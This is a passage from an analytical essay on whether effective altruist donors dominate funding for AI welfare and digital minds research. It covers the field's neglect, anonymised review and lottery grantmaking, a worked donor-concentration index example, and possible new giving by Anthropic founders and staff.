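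The 2023 report by Butlin and colleagues is a mixed case. Most of its authors declared no money from effective altruists and would presumably have kept studying consciousness anyway. But without the workshops that EA organisations supported, they might have written separate papers, and the shared list of indicators that later researchers use might not exist.

University salaries do much less for people without a permanent post. Sentience Institute staff said each hiring round drew several very strong applicants they would have loved to hire, including new PhDs facing a very difficult academic job market. In its 2026 call, Longview offered to pay for graduate study, postdoctoral research and "course buy-outs", which release an academic from teaching. A buy-out helps someone who already has a salary work faster, but a postdoctoral grant can determine whether someone works on the subject at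 all.

Nonprofits depend on donors even more. Eleos AI has no university to keep paying its staff if its gifts and grants stop. The training fellowships that bring newcomers into the field would probably shrink too. So the claim that most of the work would not exist without these donors is plausible for Eleos and the fellowships, but much less so for papers by tenured philosophers.

Some of the missing work might also have appeared later with other funding. 80,000 Hours considers the objection that interest in AI welfare will grow once advanced systems are widespread, and that the systems may argue for their own interests. It replies that people may care more about what AI can do for them or to them, and that companies can train a system not to speak up. If 80,000 Hours is wrong, EA money brought the research forward by some years, but other funders could also have paid for it.

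### Why neglect does not settle the charge

The reply is most convincing as a defense of the funders' motives. A donor trying to control a field would not usually encourage others to fund it, but Longview has advertised its unfunded proposals to other donors, and 80,000 Hours wants governments to pay for research because it expects the private sector to invest too little. Good Ventures gave up influence it could easily have bought when it declined to enter the field in 2024.

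A field can become captured without anyone planning it, simply because no one else funds it. Pointing to the lack of other funders settles who is to blame, but leaves open whether donors select people and questions that fit their worldview (premise 3) and whether differently funded researchers would reach other conclusions (premise 4). Anyone who gives this reply also practically concedes premise 1, that a few EA-aligned funders supply most of the money.

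An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows why premise 3 needs its own answer. The manager of Longview Philanthropy's Digital Sentience Fund wrote that he aims to make the long-term future go well, assuming that AI does not take over, through work that bears fairly directly on the wellbeing of AI systems. A commenter endorsed Longview's fund for frontier AI but declined to endorse this one. He worried that it would recruit people to ask whether AI systems are conscious, when he wanted them to ask what kinds of minds a spacefaring civilisation should eventually create in enormous numbers. Another participant replied that the answer to his question would depend largely on politics, and that the best preparation was to study near-future systems and earn a reputation for good research.

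All three judged the research by its effect on the distant future. A neuroscientist who only wants to know whether a chatbot feels anything could still get money from such a fund, and the manager said that broad empirical and philosophical work was among the best ways to reach his goal. But someone who rejects longtermism would have ranked the same proposals by a different standard, and the shortage of other donors does not explain why the fund uses this one. Longview sends reports on its private funds, including this one, only to donors. Longview says this lets it support riskier or confidential projects, but the practice also makes the fund's choices harder for outsiders to check.

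The fewer other funders there are, the better neglect of the field explains why its funding is concentrated. But researchers with fewer alternatives also depend more on their current funder and have more to lose by displeasing it.

A donor in a neglected field can limit her influence, however. In its 2021 call for smaller projects, Templeton World Charity Foundation asked applicants to leave their names off their project descriptions so that outside reviewers would not know whose they were. It rejected applications that scored below the median and then chose at random among the rest, each of which had about an even chance. Its stated reason was that review scores are a useful but imperfect guide to quality. The foundation's staff still decided which proposals, up to fifty, went to reviewers, so its preferences could affect who entered the draw.

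Templeton money also supports registered reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. Center for Open Science's *New Grant in Consciousness Research with $1.125M to be Awarded* announces a competition for consciousness researchers who use this format. Registered reports make it much harder for anyone to bury a result they dislike. They would suit surveys and experiments on chatbots better than philosophical arguments. EA-aligned funders could adopt both practices, but Longview might have to relax its preference for applicants "committed to high-impact work", because a reviewer can hardly judge that commitment from an anonymous proposal.

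### What happens if the largest donor leaves

A critic who objects to one donor's large share of the money should care how that share falls. Suppose a field receives $10 million a year, with $8 million from one donor and $1 million from each of two others. The largest donor's share can fall because new donors arrive or because she leaves. The table also gives the concentration index, which is the sum of the squared shares.

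| Case | Field's yearly income | Largest original donor's share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 million | 80% | 0.66 |
| Ten new donors give $1 million each | $20 million | 40% | 0.19 |
| The donor leaves and nobody replaces her | $2 million | 0% | 0.50 |

Both changes lower her share and the index. Her departure is the better outcome by her share alone, which falls to zero, but it also removes four-fifths of the field's income, and most of the people she paid would have to find other work. Only new donors make the field less dependent on her while keeping the research going.

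Some critics might accept the smaller field. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, Mark MacCarthy argues in a Brookings Institution article that other challenges deserve scarce resources more than the moral status of AI does. Someone who agrees with him could welcome the donor's departure. But his argument is a reason to spend less on the subject, and it would apply equally if the money came from many unconnected donors.

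### Whether the movement's name deters other donors

Effective altruists may have contributed to the neglect they describe. A foundation might avoid the field because it doesn't want to be publicly associated with the movement, or because it assumes that the movement's rich donors already fund the field adequately. No one has surveyed foundations about either reason, so the evidence is indirect.

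Some scientists with other funders signed the 2023 report despite the association. But those funders were supporting individual scientists, which carries less risk than opening a programme on AI welfare. The report also came out well before the political attacks of 2026, which have given US government agencies an obvious reason to avoid the subject. No agency is known to have rejected a proposal for that reason.

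The subject itself may deter funders more than the identity of existing donors does. 80,000 Hours attributes the shortage of funders to the field's newness and its concern with nonhuman interests, and a foundation deterred by either would stay away regardless of who else was giving. Sentience Institute staff gave another explanation for their own fundraising difficulties. Their work fell between two causes, animal advocacy and longtermism, and they found it hard to raise money for it even among donors who already knew the movement well.

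### New money from Anthropic

Anthropic's founders and staff could give the field far more than it has ever had. Sergio Diaz says in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, roughly $37.8 billion at the valuation he used. He takes this from another forum post, and the figures are rough. He estimates the whole pool, including employees' shares, at "nine or ten figures", which is less than the founders' part alone. He warns that the money may never appear if Anthropic or the AI industry collapses.

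Diaz expects a substantial fraction of the $37.8 billion to go to causes other than AI, such as global health, and no founder is known to have promised any of it to digital minds research. Even so, 0.1% of the total would be $37.8 million, more than five times the combined value of the recorded grants with a named donor and a published amount.

Such gifts would add donors, but not necessarily donors with different views. Diaz says that many of these people signed the Giving What We Can pledge before they worked on AI and hold values close to the movement's. They would also have the financial conflict of interest that some effective altruists already worry about. A grantee who found that Anthropic was mistreating its models would be reporting on the source of her salary. Both problems would be smaller for scientists at a government agency.

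Much would depend on who advises the new donors. Rethink Priorities expects "many new major donors" to begin exploring effective giving in 2026 and hopes to help them compare causes. It also does its own digital minds research. Longview offers people who give more than $100,000 access to its Digital Sentience Fund. Pooling money can let one organization decide for many donors. In 2025, for example, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to Longview's public fund for emerging technology, and Longview's grantmakers decided how to spend it.

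Suppose the ten new donors in the invented example are Anthropic employees. If each decides alone, the index falls to 0.19. If all ten follow the adviser who already directs the largest donor's $8 million, that adviser controls $18 million of the field's $20 million, and the index becomes

0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815.

This is higher than the 0.66 at the start. The field would have thirteen donors and twice as much money, but an applicant the adviser turned down could seek support only from the two donors who give $1 million each.
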